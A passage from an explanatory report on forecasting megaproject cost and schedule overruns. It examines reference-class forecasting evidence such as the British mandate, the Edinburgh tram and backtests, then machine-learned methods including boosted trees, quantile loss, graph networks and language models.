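Some projects have no obvious reference class. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan (2024) propose comparing one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. The management scholar Graham Winch argues that megaprojects are relatively unique, and Cantarelli and colleagues take this as a reason to consider grouping projects by complexity as well as industry. They add that choosing a class always involves judgement, and want researchers to test how much the results vary when different managers choose. The choice of class matters because a sponsor who dislikes an uplift can look for a class with a smaller one.

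### The British mandate and the Edinburgh tram

Britain was the first country to require such corrections. The Treasury commissioned the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald to review 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years, each costing more than £40 million. Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) found that capital costs had overrun by 47 per cent on average under conventional procurement. In 2003, the Treasury told officials to adjust their estimates for optimism, and its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* supplied generic percentages for use where no better evidence existed. Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) then gave the Department for Transport uplifts for particular types of project. From August 2004, local authorities had to apply uplifts when they sought government funding for transport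 projects. Denmark later made RCF mandatory for large road and rail projects.

Flyvbjerg's guidance took its uplifts from distributions of past overruns, as in the formula above. Mott MacDonald's instead gave each project type a starting percentage, which planners could reduce as they showed that they were managing the risks. For unusual civil engineering, the percentage started at 66 and could fall to 6. This rewards good preparation, but it also relies on the planners' judgement, which the correction was meant to check.

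The first recorded use of reference-class forecasting in practice was in October 2004, when the engineering consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the plans for one line of the Edinburgh tram for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had a base estimate of £255 million and had added 25 per cent for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the new rail uplifts and got £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. It warned that even these figures were probably low, because the plan was at an earlier stage than the projects behind the uplifts.

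The promoter then moved away from it in steps. In 2005, the planners wanted to classify the tram as standard civil engineering, a category for which Mott MacDonald's evidence came from three road projects. That classification gave them a starting uplift of 44 per cent, which they cut to 24 per cent because of progress in managing 237 identified risks. The final business case of 2007 dropped the uplift and relied instead on a Monte Carlo simulation, in which planners give each risk a likelihood and a cost and a computer combines them at random thousands of times. The simulation produced a risk allowance of 15 per cent, which the business case described as P90, although the historical P90 for rail was 68 per cent.

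The planners argued that their allowance was more cautious than the official formula. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recalculated it from the project's own figures and found that the formula required £72.6 million, compared with the project's £51.6 million. The tram overran by 52 per cent in real terms. A P80 budget for rail would have covered that overrun if it is measured from the base estimate. If it is measured from the approved £498 million, which included about £49 million of contingency, the cost rose by about 69 per cent over the base estimate, roughly the P90 uplift.

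Flyvbjerg designed the uplifts, so he was hardly a neutral judge of a project that ignored them, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The case is still weak evidence for RCF's accuracy, because one project can't validate a distribution. It is better evidence that requiring uplifts did not guarantee planners would use them in full, since Flyvbjerg and Budzier judged that comparable projects at the time generally treated risk in a similar way to the tram.

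### Did British overruns fall?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the most ambitious study of the mandate. Park collected 39 British transport projects that cost over $100 million each, received government approval after 2003 and were complete before 2019. Their average overrun was 5 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in Mott MacDonald's review. Park also compared them with 68 American projects whose sponsors had used Monte Carlo simulation without RCF. Britain budgeted its projects at P50 and the United States at P70.

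| | 39 British projects | 68 American projects |
|---|---|---|
| Intended share within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Actual share within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard deviation | 39.7% | 27.2% |

The overruns of 38 and 5 per cent are not directly comparable because they come from different mixes of projects. Mott MacDonald's 50 projects included hospitals, prisons, defence equipment and computer systems, while Park's 39 were all transport projects, 35 of them roads. Even before the mandate, roads overran by much less than 38 per cent. Compared with Flyvbjerg's earlier road average of 20.4 per cent, the British roads' 4.7 per cent is a fall of about 16 percentage points, about half the 33-point fall between the original figures.

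Park also measured overruns from budgets that included contingency, so adding an uplift would lower the measured overrun even if planners forecast no better than before. Raising every budget by the 15 per cent road uplift would by itself turn an average overrun of 20.4 per cent into 4.7 per cent, the figure Park found. The match is partly luck, because Flyvbjerg's roads came from several countries and British projects may not all have used 15 per cent. But RCF is supposed to work this way, by correcting the budget without improving the base estimate.

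The British budgets were about right on average but badly wrong for many individual projects. Overruns ranged from −58 to 176 per cent, and their standard deviation of about 40 points was no smaller than the 30 points in Flyvbjerg's earlier road data. A single percentage uplift would be expected to correct the average without reducing the spread. Similarly, the predictions of the students in the first section lost their bias without becoming more accurate.

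The American comparison at least covers similar types of project in the same period. The American sponsors were overconfident, since only 53 per cent of their projects stayed within their P70 budgets. When Park raised the British budgets to P70 on paper, the British projects' costs were on average 4.7 per cent below them. The gap between the countries was statistically significant, though the evidence was weaker for roads alone (p = 0.085). The countries also differ in how they fund, approve and build projects, so the study cannot isolate the effect of RCF.

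Park thinks the results support Kahneman, who believed the outside view can correct deliberate understatement as well as honest optimism, provided an independent body does the checking. Flyvbjerg is more doubtful, because sponsors who understate costs on purpose don't want accurate forecasts. A lower average overrun doesn't show who is right, because a larger budget reduces measured overruns whatever their cause.

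British road-building may also have improved for other reasons. *Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) examined all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. The median overrun was 2.4 per cent, and in the later half of the period the typical scheme finished 6 per cent under budget. Most of these schemes cost tens of millions of pounds, far less than a megaproject. Chapman credits better cost estimation, stricter approval, new procurement methods, better programme management and lessons from earlier schemes. RCF could have contributed to the better estimation and stricter approval without explaining the whole change.

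If planners have improved, an uplift based on their predecessors' overruns will be too large. In 2012, an official at the Department for Transport told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that the optimism allowances in appraisals had become too high compared with actual project costs. A reference class therefore needs regular updating, yet the British rail guidance in force in December 2015 still used the data from 2004.

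The samples of privately financed projects are too small to support any conclusion. Their average overrun rose from 1 per cent across 11 projects in Mott MacDonald's review to 9 per cent across 8 projects in Park's sample. In *An Examination of the UK Treasury's Evidence Base for Cost and Time*, Pollock, Price and Player (2007) had already criticised the only study that the Treasury cited to compare private finance with ordinary procurement. It covered 11 of 451 privately financed projects, and they found its results uninterpretable because of selection bias, the small sample and flaws in the analysis. This study appears to have been Mott MacDonald's review, which also covered 11 privately financed projects.

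### Backtests on finished projects

Most other evidence comes from backtests, in which researchers apply a method to finished projects as if they did not know the outcome. A backtest can compare two methods on the same projects, which Park's study could not do. But it covers only approved, completed projects, whose sponsors had no chance to react to the corrected forecast.

The Hong Kong study included a backtest of 18 roads, using estimates from the stage when the government accepted a project in principle. The researchers left out each road in turn, calculated the uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether they would have covered the omitted road's overrun. The P50 uplift was sufficient for 9 of the 18 roads and the P80 uplift for 14, or 78 per cent. The researchers concluded that their reference class was robust.

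But nine roads will pass the P50 test whatever the overruns are, as long as the two middle values differ. If the road left out is one of the nine with the smallest overruns, the median of the other 17 must be higher than its overrun. If it is one of the nine with the largest, the median must be lower. The P80 result is almost as predetermined. The test confirms that the researchers calculated the percentiles correctly, but not that the uplifts would suit the next road. Calculating uplifts from the earlier roads and testing them on the later ones would have been more informative.

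The study's uplifts do show how the correction should shrink as plans mature:

| Stage of the estimate | Cost uplift, P50 | Cost uplift, P80 | Schedule uplift, P50 | Schedule uplift, P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in principle | 13% | 44% | 26% | 75% |
| Resources earmarked | 7% | 34% | 22% | 53% |
| Ready for tender | −1% | 14% | 8% | 26% |

By the time a road was ready for tender, the median cost estimate needed no upward correction, but the schedule still did, which is a reason to correct more than costs. The British Treasury wanted adjustments for costs, duration and benefits, but Park notes that the Department for Transport applied reference-class forecasting only to costs.

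Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared RCF with Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management (EVM), two methods that project managers already use. EVM projects the final cost from the work completed and the money spent so far. They used data from one construction project and four reference classes, ranging from construction in general to only the finishing of offices. Cantarelli and colleagues report that RCF did better on accuracy, stability and timeliness (how well it forecast at different stages of the project). A second study by Batselier and Vanhoucke, on 23 completed construction projects, reached a similar result.

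RCF's advantage in stability means little, because RCF makes one forecast before work starts and never changes it. A forecast that ignored the project would be just as stable. The accuracy result is more useful, but RCF beat the other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. These results don't show how the methods would compare on a megaproject, where sufficiently similar past projects are harder to find.

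Other backtests are mostly favourable. Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that uplifts improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, especially forecasts made before the design stage. Liu and colleagues (2018) built a reference class from 30 long bridges in China, and the corrected estimate for the Hangzhou Bay Bridge was closer to the final cost than the original estimate. Lordan-Perret and colleagues (2023) had mixed results for the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants: reference-class forecasting tended to do better than traditional estimates at high levels of confidence, but traditional estimates could do better at moderate levels.

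### Denmark, Iceland and the World Bank's dams

The best-known failure is a Danish project to replace all the country's railway signals. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed it over several years. In January 2009, the Danish parliament granted the project 23.6 billion kroner, a budget the state rail infrastructure agency had set with RCF. The project went to plan at first, but in November 2015 the agency announced that it was harder than expected. The chief executive, the chief financial officer and the programme's director resigned soon afterwards. Over the next two years, the new management said that the project would use up its whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned.

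Themsen concludes that RCF did not produce an accurate estimate, and argues that it can't remove bias because people and organisations with their own aims produce every estimate. One bad outcome can't refute the method, since one in five projects should exceed a budget set at P80. But the case supports the narrower claim that a cost uplift does not cover delays or cuts in scope. An agency that spends its reserve, delivers less and finishes nine years late has missed its forecast, even if the final cost stays close to the budget.

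Iceland's transport estimates needed little correction. Fridgeirsson (2016) studied 110 projects there and saw no urgent need for the road administration to adopt reference-class forecasting, because its existing method worked well enough. Estimates for the Hong Kong roads that were ready for tender and for the Swedish projects at their formal go-ahead also had small average errors. Where estimates are already close to unbiased, a well-chosen class will produce a P50 uplift near zero, while a generic uplift from another country would make the estimates worse.

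A more basic limitation is that correcting cost estimates may not lead to better investment decisions. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) examined what would have happened if planners had used RCF to correct the cost estimates for 57 hydropower projects before approval. The World Bank financed the projects, which were built between 1975 and 2015. According to Cantarelli and colleagues' summary of this backtest, the correction would have stopped some dams that cost more than they were worth, but also others whose benefits exceeded their actual costs. On balance, it would not have improved the economic performance of the bank's hydropower projects.

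In an invented example, a bank is considering two dams, each with a base estimate of 1 billion and expected benefits of 1.6 billion. The first will cost 1.2 billion and the second 2.5 billion. Adding the average overrun for dams, 96 per cent, raises both estimates to 1.96 billion, so the bank rejects both. It avoids a loss of 0.9 billion on the second dam but gives up a gain of 0.4 billion on the first. With more dams like the first and fewer like the second, the correction would do more harm than good, even if the corrected estimates were right on average. To approve the first dam and reject the second, the bank would need a forecast that distinguished between them before construction.

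### What the research supports

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on RCF and found substantial evidence that it predicts project costs more accurately. They also call the results mixed and say the question may not be settled. They think most criticism concerns how people apply the method, not its basic logic. They consider combinations of RCF with other techniques promising, but the favourable studies usually cover few projects or a narrow type of project. An earlier review by Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma (2017) found no experimental, statistically validated research on RCF outside engineering.

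The 61 articles are also weaker evidence than they may appear. Many describe single cases or propose new variants, and the backtests often show little more than that adding past overruns to similar estimates makes them less biased. That is enough to justify an uplift when a sponsor offers no good evidence that a project will do better than its predecessors. There is much less evidence that P80 and P90 budgets will be sufficient 80% and 90% of the time, or that RCF helps governments choose better projects. The evidence also includes few megaprojects, as only 30 of Park's 107 projects cost more than a billion dollars.

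The Hong Kong study proposes splitting the reserve so that managers don't spend a larger budget just because it is there. A contract manager could draw on the first 10 per cent, the project manager on another 10, and only the officials in charge of the whole portfolio on a further 20. About half of the Hong Kong projects spent less than their early budgets, which suggests that managers don't always use up what they are given, though the researchers thought this pattern unusual. Cantarelli and colleagues want future studies to follow projects after the uplift to see whether they stay within the larger budget or grow to fill it.

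## How does a machine-learned cost or schedule forecast work?

A computer fits a learned model to records of past projects. Each record contains features, which are facts such as the project's type, length and base estimate, and a target, which is the outcome to predict. The computer adjusts the model's rule until its forecasts are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, as measured by a formula called the loss. Developers then test the rule on projects they left out of the fitting, because a flexible rule can match the records it was fitted to almost perfectly and still forecast new projects badly.

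A model may be trained to predict the final cost, the overrun on the base estimate, the duration of a single task, or only a category. *Construction Schedule Risk Analysis* (Fitzsimmons, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier model that sorted projects by whether their delay was below 30 per cent, between 30 and 60 per cent, or above 60 per cent, so it could not distinguish a delay of 61 per cent from one of 600 per cent.

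### Trees as conditional reference classes

A decision tree is the design closest to RCF. It splits past projects with a yes-or-no question about one feature, splits the resulting groups again, and forecasts the average outcome of the group that the new project falls into. At each split, the computer tries the available questions and keeps the one that most reduces the error.

Suppose 40 completed rail projects overran by 40 per cent on average. The 10 with much tunnelling averaged 70 per cent, and the 30 without it averaged 30 per cent. An analyst using one reference class would forecast a 40 per cent overrun for every new railway. A decision tree that splits the projects by tunnelling would forecast 70 per cent for a railway with much tunnelling and 30 per cent for one without it. Each final group in the tree is a reference class defined by project features. Because software sets the boundaries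 between groups, a sponsor has less room to pick a flattering class, though somebody still decides which projects and features go into the data.

As with any reference class, a narrower group gives a less certain average. The standard error, the typical error of an average taken from a limited sample, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. If overruns have a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error is about 8 points for all 40 projects and about 16 for the 10 with tunnels. The split is still worthwhile if the group averages are roughly right, because a forecast of 40 points would be 30 points too low for a typical tunnelled project. If the tunnelled projects' true average were only 10 points above that of all railways, the average for all 40 projects would be the better forecast, because the break-even difference in this example is about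 14 points.

The data may not show clearly which situation applies. The 40-point gap between the two groups has a standard error of about 18 points. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance if tunnelling were the only feature tested, but a tree-fitting program tests many. If each of 20 irrelevant features has an independent 5 per cent chance of looking important, at least one probably will.

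Even a well-chosen split leaves most of the uncertainty, because individual tunnelled projects still vary by 50 points around their average. Splitting the single class reduces the typical error for a tunnelled project only from about 59 points to about 52.

Most practical models combine many small trees by a method called boosting. In the rail example, the model starts by forecasting 40 per cent for every project. This is 30 points too low for tunnelled projects and 10 too high for the others, so the first tree supplies those corrections. The model applies only a tenth of each, giving 43 and 39 per cent, and the next tree corrects part of the remaining error. After ten rounds, the forecasts are about 60 and 33 per cent. Stopping there keeps the forecast for a tunnelled railway between the average for all railways and the average for its own small group. Kahneman and Tversky advised human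 forecasters to make a similar compromise. Developers usually choose when to stop by checking the error on projects outside the training data.

Later trees can split on other features, such as country or type of contract. The final forecast adds up corrections from many overlapping groups, so the developer does not have to find past projects that match the new one in every respect. In *Advancing Digital Project Management Through AI*, Lekraik and Ojekemi (2025) used LightGBM, a popular boosting program, to predict cost overruns.

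Clustering, another way to form classes by computer, groups projects with similar features. In *The C-BA method*, Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues applied it to 90 megaprojects at the start, at 50 per cent progress and on completion. Planners can compare a current project with the past ones in its group, but the method does not produce an exact forecast. Clustering also doesn't form groups to predict a particular outcome, so projects in the same group can have overrun by very different amounts.

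### Forecasting a P80

A tree fitted to minimise squared errors forecasts an average, but a funder who wants an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget needs the P80. Developers can get it by changing the loss. For an outcome y, a forecast q and a chosen probability τ, the quantile loss is:

loss = max(τ(y − q), (τ − 1)(y − q))

Suppose τ is 0.8 and the forecast overrun is 30 per cent. If the actual overrun is 50 per cent, the loss is 0.8 × 20 = 16. If it is 10 per cent, the loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4. A forecast that is 20 points too low therefore incurs four times the loss of one that is 20 points too high.

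Raising the forecast by one point reduces the total loss by 0.8 for each past project whose overrun is above the forecast and adds 0.2 for each one below, so the loss is lowest when four-fifths of the projects lie below. In the earlier example of ten projects with overruns of 0 to 150 per cent, any forecast from 50 to 80 per cent gives the lowest loss, and the RCF uplift was 50. A quantile model with no features is therefore ordinary reference-class forecasting, and each useful feature adapts the uplift to the project.

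### Models of single activities

The schedule of a large project lists thousands of activities, their planned durations and the links between them. For instance, a crew can't lay track until another has finished the ground beneath it. An activity-level model learns how long past activities took compared with their plans, rather than treating each project as one record. It forecasts how long each activity in the new schedule will take, and a simulation then uses these forecasts to estimate the completion date.

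Fitzsimmons and colleagues built such a model using 302 British projects from 2007 to 2019, with 293,263 tasks in total. They had collected 560 files, but nearly half were corrupt or lacked a usable record of planned and actual dates. The model predicted how far each task would overrun its planned duration. Builders often start the next task before a late one has finished, so the researchers counted the late task only up to the start of the next to avoid exaggerating the delay in the simulation.

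The model first converts each task's description into numbers. A typical description has five to ten words, such as "Install Drainage Run 5 to Manhole CP03". Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The model uses these numbers to sort tasks into 20 topics, so two drainage tasks can be in the same topic even if their wording differs. The probability that a task would deviate from its planned duration ranged from 29 to 57 per cent across topics.

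A Bayesian network, which combines the probabilities associated with several features, then estimates how likely the task is to deviate. The most informative features were whether the previous linked task had deviated and how many other tasks were under way at the same time. A support vector machine, a standard method for fitting curved relationships, estimates the size of the deviation. It explained 24 per cent of the variation in task deviations when it used four selected features, but only 8 per cent when it used all of them.

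To simulate the project, the computer draws a random number to decide whether each task deviates from the plan. If a task does, the computer varies the predicted deviation at random, with a standard deviation of a third of the prediction, so predicted growth of 30 per cent usually becomes growth of between 20 and 40 per cent. Whether a task deviates affects the odds that the next one will. The researchers simulated each test project 100 or 500 times to obtain a range of completion dates.

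### Graph networks

Graph neural networks learn from both activities and the links between them. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari, 2025) represents a project as a graph of activities and resources, such as workers and equipment. A link can mean that one activity must precede another, that a worker is assigned to an activity, or that two workers share an activity. Each activity starts with a list of numbers, including its planned duration, planned cost and number of predecessors. The network repeatedly combines each activity's list with those of its neighbours, using weights learned in training. After three rounds, the forecast for one activity can draw on data about others three links away.

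For each activity, the network outputs a forecast duration μ and a standard deviation σ. If the activity actually takes T days, the loss is:

loss = (T − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ

Suppose a forecast is wrong by 10 days. The loss is about 3.6 if the stated standard deviation was 5 days, 2.8 if it was 10 and 3.1 if it was 20, so the formula penalises stating either too little uncertainty or too much. Further terms compare the project's forecast total cost and duration with the actual figures, so that the activity forecasts also combine into realistic totals.

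On artificial projects, this network's average error was 15 per cent lower than that of an ordinary neural network that ignored the links. But the artificial planners did not commit the planning fallacy, because the researchers created each planner's estimate by multiplying the true value by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2, so the estimates were right on average. A network trained on such data learns to filter out random error but has no optimism to correct. The other tests used simulated schedules and three sets of 81 to 161 software projects, for which the researchers often had to construct the links.

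Other researchers also use graphs to capture dependencies. *Construction Delay Prediction Model Using a Relationship-Aware Multihead Graph Attention Network* applies them to progress records, and *Identity-embedded graph neural networks* (2026) uses them to forecast the cost performance of individual activities.

nPlan's *Model Performance 101* (2023) describes a commercial graph network built on a collection of 539,569 schedules with about 359 million activities. It gives each activity its own distribution of possible durations, which a simulation combines into a range of completion dates.

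In a conventional schedule risk analysis, experts meet to list risks, and analysts may first condense tens of thousands of activities into a couple of hundred. They then typically give each activity a best and a worst case. If no worst case exceeds 130 per cent of the activity's planned duration, a simulation based only on those durations can never show the project taking more than 130 per cent of its planned time. Phillips, Amratia and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Implementation of AI-based risk management processes on construction megaprojects*, argue that learned distributions avoid these shortcuts and capture rare, long delays. Dev Amratia is nPlan's chief executive, but the arithmetic supports the criticism of fixed worst cases.

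Machine-learned forecasts can also be faster to produce. The Transpennine Route Upgrade, a multi-billion-pound rail programme in northern England, could run the conventional analysis across all its work only every three to six months. According to Construction Management's *Transpennine Route Upgrade de-risks with nPlan’s AI-led forecasting*, the programme's managers planned to replace that analysis with a model trained on their own past schedules, which they could run whenever a schedule changed.

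### How activity delays combine

Delays to activities in sequence add up. When several activities must finish before the next can start, the slowest one sets the date, so a project can finish late even if every forecast is right on average. Suppose two crews work in parallel and each is equally likely to take 10 or 20 weeks. Each averages 15 weeks, but both finish in 10 weeks only one time in four, so the next activity starts after 17.5 weeks on average. Schedulers call this merge bias. A planner who adds average durations along one path will miss it. Total cost doesn't have this bias, because the project pays for both crews whichever finishes first.

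The spread of possible dates depends on whether delays tend to occur together. Fitzsimmons and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between a task's deviation and that of the linked task before it. Suppose, for example, that 100 activities run in sequence, each taking 10 days on average with a standard deviation of 4 days. The total averages 1,000 days in each row below, and the last column is calculated as if the total followed a bell curve.

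| How the delays are related | Standard deviation of the total | Days above average needed for P80 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 days | 34 |
| Correlation of 0.22 between neighbours, fading along the chain | 50 days | 42 |
| Correlation of 0.22 between every pair | 191 days | 161 |

When delays are independent, slow activities and quick ones largely cancel out. Correlation between neighbouring activities reduces this cancelling only a little, but a cause that affects every activity makes the reserve needed for P80 almost five times as large. Optimism can be such a cause, because a planner who underestimates one activity is likely to underestimate the others too.

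The British simulation passes the effect of a deviation from one task to the next, so it resembles the second row more than the third. Mirjalili and colleagues acknowledge that their network treats activity errors as independent after accounting for the graph, although project-wide optimism would correlate them. A model can forecast each activity well and still give too narrow a range for the whole project if its simulation leaves out shared causes.

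Where paths merge, correlation reduces the average delay. If the two crews in the earlier example were always slow at the same time, the next activity would start after 15 weeks on average instead of 17.5. A good simulation therefore has to represent both the links in the schedule and the causes that activities share.

### Language models that read project documents

At the approval stage, much of the useful information is in business cases, ground surveys and draft contracts. Language models, which learn from very large collections of text, can take these documents as input without someone first putting their contents into a table.

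The simplest method is to give a language model the project's documents and ask for a cost or a date. Carpenter and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Cost and Duration*, explored using language models to estimate software projects. A general model's answer may be well informed, but nobody has fitted the model to the outcomes of similar projects. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model given a simple prompt predicted loan repayment and returns less accurately than boosted trees on all three measures. Its raw predictions were also much worse than always predicting the average. Loans differ from railways, and this was only the researchers' first prompt, so the result does not set a limit on what language models can do. Still, it is a reason to check their answers against past outcomes and correct them if necessary, as RCF does with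 planners' estimates.

A language model can also convert a document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, explains that researchers can then use these numbers as features in a model trained on known outcomes. A remark in a business case that the ground survey is incomplete could then influence the forecast even if nobody had recorded it as a feature. Training such a model is difficult because an embedding can easily contain more numbers than there are comparable projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists an earlier study that looked for warning signs in the language of business cases. It covered six Dutch government projects, four of which had overrun by more than 100 per cent.

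A third use is to prepare the input for an activity-level model. nPlan used its models, which include language models, to fill in missing activities in a schedule and break summary activities into detailed ones. Experts shown three generated versions alongside the real one mistook a generated version for the real one about 80 per cent of the time, close to the 75 per cent expected from guessing. This could allow activity-level forecasts earlier, when planners have only an outline schedule, but the project may not need every activity that looks plausible to an expert.

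Language models are hard to test on famous projects because their training data may include the outcomes. A model given the 1957 plans for the Sydney Opera House could reproduce the final cost instead of forecasting it, and deleting the name might not stop it from identifying the building. *Large Language Models* therefore counts a test as valid only if the model's training data contain none of the test cases. The safest test uses projects that finished after the training data ended. Since megaprojects commonly take more than a decade, the model would probably be obsolete before many of its forecasts could be scored.

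### Few comparable projects

All these designs need past cases, and there are few megaprojects of any one kind. *Predictive Framework for Dominant Delay Risks in Metallurgical Projects* (Pandey and Garg, 2026) used data on 20 completed projects and 39 delay events to study delays to Indian steel and aluminium megaprojects. A sample of that size can suggest which risks tend to occur together, but it is too small to split by several features at once.

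Activity-level models only partly avoid this problem. One project supplies hundreds or thousands of records, but its tasks share managers, ground conditions and funding, so each additional task adds less information than a task from another project would. The 302 British projects averaged 971 tasks each. If just a tenth of the variation in task delays came from causes shared across a whole project, the 293,263 tasks would give an estimate of the average delay about as precise as one from 3,000 independent tasks. A model learning the effect of something that happens once per project, such as a change of sponsor, would have only 302 cases.

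Counting schedules can overstate the amount of data in the same way, because planners save many versions of them. nPlan set aside 30 per cent of its projects for testing, and its test set contained 14,184. If that was the full 30 per cent, the 539,569 schedules come from about 47,000 projects. The collection is still very large, but it covers projects of many kinds and sizes, including high-rise housing and shipbuilding. A model that does well across all of them may do less well on the few nuclear stations.

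Developers can supplement a small dataset by training the model first on related or artificial projects, which helps most when data is scarcest. Mirjalili and colleagues tried this with simulated schedules. Training first on artificial projects cut the network's error by 18 per cent when they used a tenth of the available training labels, but by only 3 per cent when they used half. The artificial projects need to resemble real ones in the respects that matter, including the planners' optimism.

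### Fat tails

The standard errors in the rail example assume that the standard deviation for railways is stable at 50 points. If the distribution has a fat enough tail, no stable value exists. Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined the ratio of actual to estimated cost in 4,677 IT projects. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost what its planners had estimated, but a few enormous overruns raised the mean to 1.8.

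For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the ratios of actual to estimated cost fitted a power law, with probability density proportional to the ratio raised to the power −2.3. Under this law, 41 per cent of the projects that reach twice their estimate also reach four times, and 16 per cent reach eight times. Ignoring the minus sign, a power law has a finite mean only if the exponent is above 2, and a finite variance only if it is above 3. At 2.3 the mean is finite but the variance is not, so the standard deviation of a sample would keep jumping as researchers added more extreme projects, and would never converge.

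Even the mean is hard to estimate. An exponent of 2.3 implies that projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their estimate on average. The researchers' uncertainty about the exponent was about 0.2 in either direction, and the average would be 6 times the estimate at 2.5 and 22 times at 2.1. In parts of the upper tail, the fitted exponent fell below 2. If that were true of the whole tail, the mean would not exist either, and the average overrun in a growing sample would tend to keep rising.

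These figures do not carry over directly to megaprojects. The average IT project in the study was estimated to cost $6.6 million, and the largest overrun came from a $1,500 job that cost $425,000. No funder could let a billion-dollar project grow by the same factor. But the sample also excluded cancelled projects, some of which were probably heading for large overruns. It is safest for a developer to check how thick the distribution's tail is before relying on averages or standard errors.

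The choice of loss function affects how much extreme outcomes distort what a model learns. Squared error weights them so heavily that one disastrous project can determine the forecast for its whole group. Quantile loss is less sensitive to them. If the worst of the ten projects in the RCF example had overrun by 1,500 per cent instead of 150, the average would have risen from 40 to 175 per cent, but the P80 uplift would have stayed at 50. A P80 forecast therefore doesn't show how bad the worst fifth of outcomes might be.

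Some design choices make training and simulation more stable but remove or understate the extreme outcomes that most threaten a sponsor's budget. Mirjalili and colleagues capped values beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles in their benchmark data. Their network also describes uncertainty with a bell curve, which they list as a limitation. In the British simulation, a task with predicted growth of 30 per cent would grow by more than 60 per cent only about once in 740 draws.

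### New sizes, prices and methods

Trees are also weak at forecasting unusually large projects. Suppose a model learns from the final costs of tunnels up to 20 kilometres long, which cost about 0.1 billion per kilometre. It groups a 50-kilometre tunnel with the longest past ones, so it forecasts about 2 billion instead of 5 billion. Predicting the percentage overrun instead reduces the problem, because the percentage applies to a base estimate that already reflects the tunnel's length. But a single tree can never forecast an overrun above the highest in its training data, and boosted trees seldom forecast one far above it. A straight-line model can, but only by assuming that the past trend continues.

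Conditions also change over time, which statisticians call drift. Developers can adjust old costs for inflation, but not so easily for new safety rules or better tunnelling machines. Phillips and colleagues report that the median project delay rose from 80 to 214 days during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model trained on earlier projects would have had no examples of this to learn from. Fitzsimmons and colleagues dropped economic conditions from their final model because these had little effect on task durations between 2007 and 2019, but a larger shock could still affect them.

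The IT data showed no significant drift in the size of overruns over 13 years, so discarding the older projects would have made the sample smaller for little benefit. Where conditions have changed, recent projects are more relevant, but a sample of those already finished is skewed towards quick ones. If a developer collects all the railways approved in 2018 and completed by 2026, the slowest will be missing, and a model trained on the rest will forecast completion dates that are too early.

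### Facts that nobody knew at the time

Leakage occurs when a model's features include information that nobody would have had when making the forecast, which can make the model look accurate in a test. *Predicting the Impact of Scope Changes on Project Cost and Schedule* (2024) fitted several models, including boosted trees, and found that actual cost and the size of the scope change were among the most influential features. Managers could use such a model during construction if "actual cost" meant spending to date. A ministry deciding whether to approve a railway would have neither figure, so the model's accuracy in a test would not show how well it could inform that decision.

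Other leaks are less obvious. The winning contractor's name, the number of design changes and a base estimate that planners revised after approval may be in the same database row as the project's location. A developer therefore needs to know when each entry was made, and should delete any made after the date of the forecast. Fitzsimmons and colleagues avoided a leak from weather data by using long-term averages for the region and month instead of the weather that occurred. Their model also uses the deviation of the previous task. It learned from recorded deviations, but for a project that has not started it has to use simulated ones, so errors early in the schedule can spread to later tasks.

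The way developers choose their test projects can also leak information. nPlan assigned whole projects at random to training or testing. Keeping every version of a project on the same side keeps the outcomes of test projects out of the training data, but a random split ignores dates. It can put some projects from the pandemic in the training data and others in the test, so the model forecasts pandemic projects after learning how late similar ones ran, which a planner in 2019 could not have known. To imitate that planner's position, a developer would have to train only on outcomes known by 2019 and test on later ones.

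## Before a project is approved, do learned models beat reference classes and expert planners?

A better forecast is most useful before approval, when a government or company can still reject the project, choose an alternative or change the design. A fair test at this stage limits the model to information the decision-makers had, and compares its forecast with both the planners' original estimate and a corrected one.

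### Why beating the planners is not enough

Suppose planners estimate four railways at 1 billion each, and the railways cost 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6 billion. The planners' average error is 0.4 billion. If earlier railways overran their estimates by 40 per cent on average, adding 40 per cent to every estimate cuts the average error to 0.15 billion. A learned model that forecasts 1.25 billion for the two cheaper railways and 1.55 billion for the two more expensive ones has an average error of 0.05 billion.

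The model reduces the planners' average error by 0.35 billion, but the uniform RCF uplift alone would have reduced it by 0.25 billion. A study that compares a model only with the planners' own estimates therefore credits the model with an improvement that RCF could have made with less effort. Few studies compare all three methods on the same projects.

### Two tests in offshore oil and gas

The two most direct comparisons both cover offshore oil and gas, and they have opposite results. In *Reference class forecasting and machine learning for improved offshore oil and gas*, Natarajan (2022) surveyed 26 industry professionals about bias and incentives, then used records of past projects to calculate reference class forecasting (RCF) uplifts for cost and schedule. Natarajan also trained boosted trees to forecast each project's most likely overruns from facts about the project. Cantarelli and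 colleagues report that RCF beat conventional forecasting, and that models trained on the same data could "significantly outperform RCF alone".

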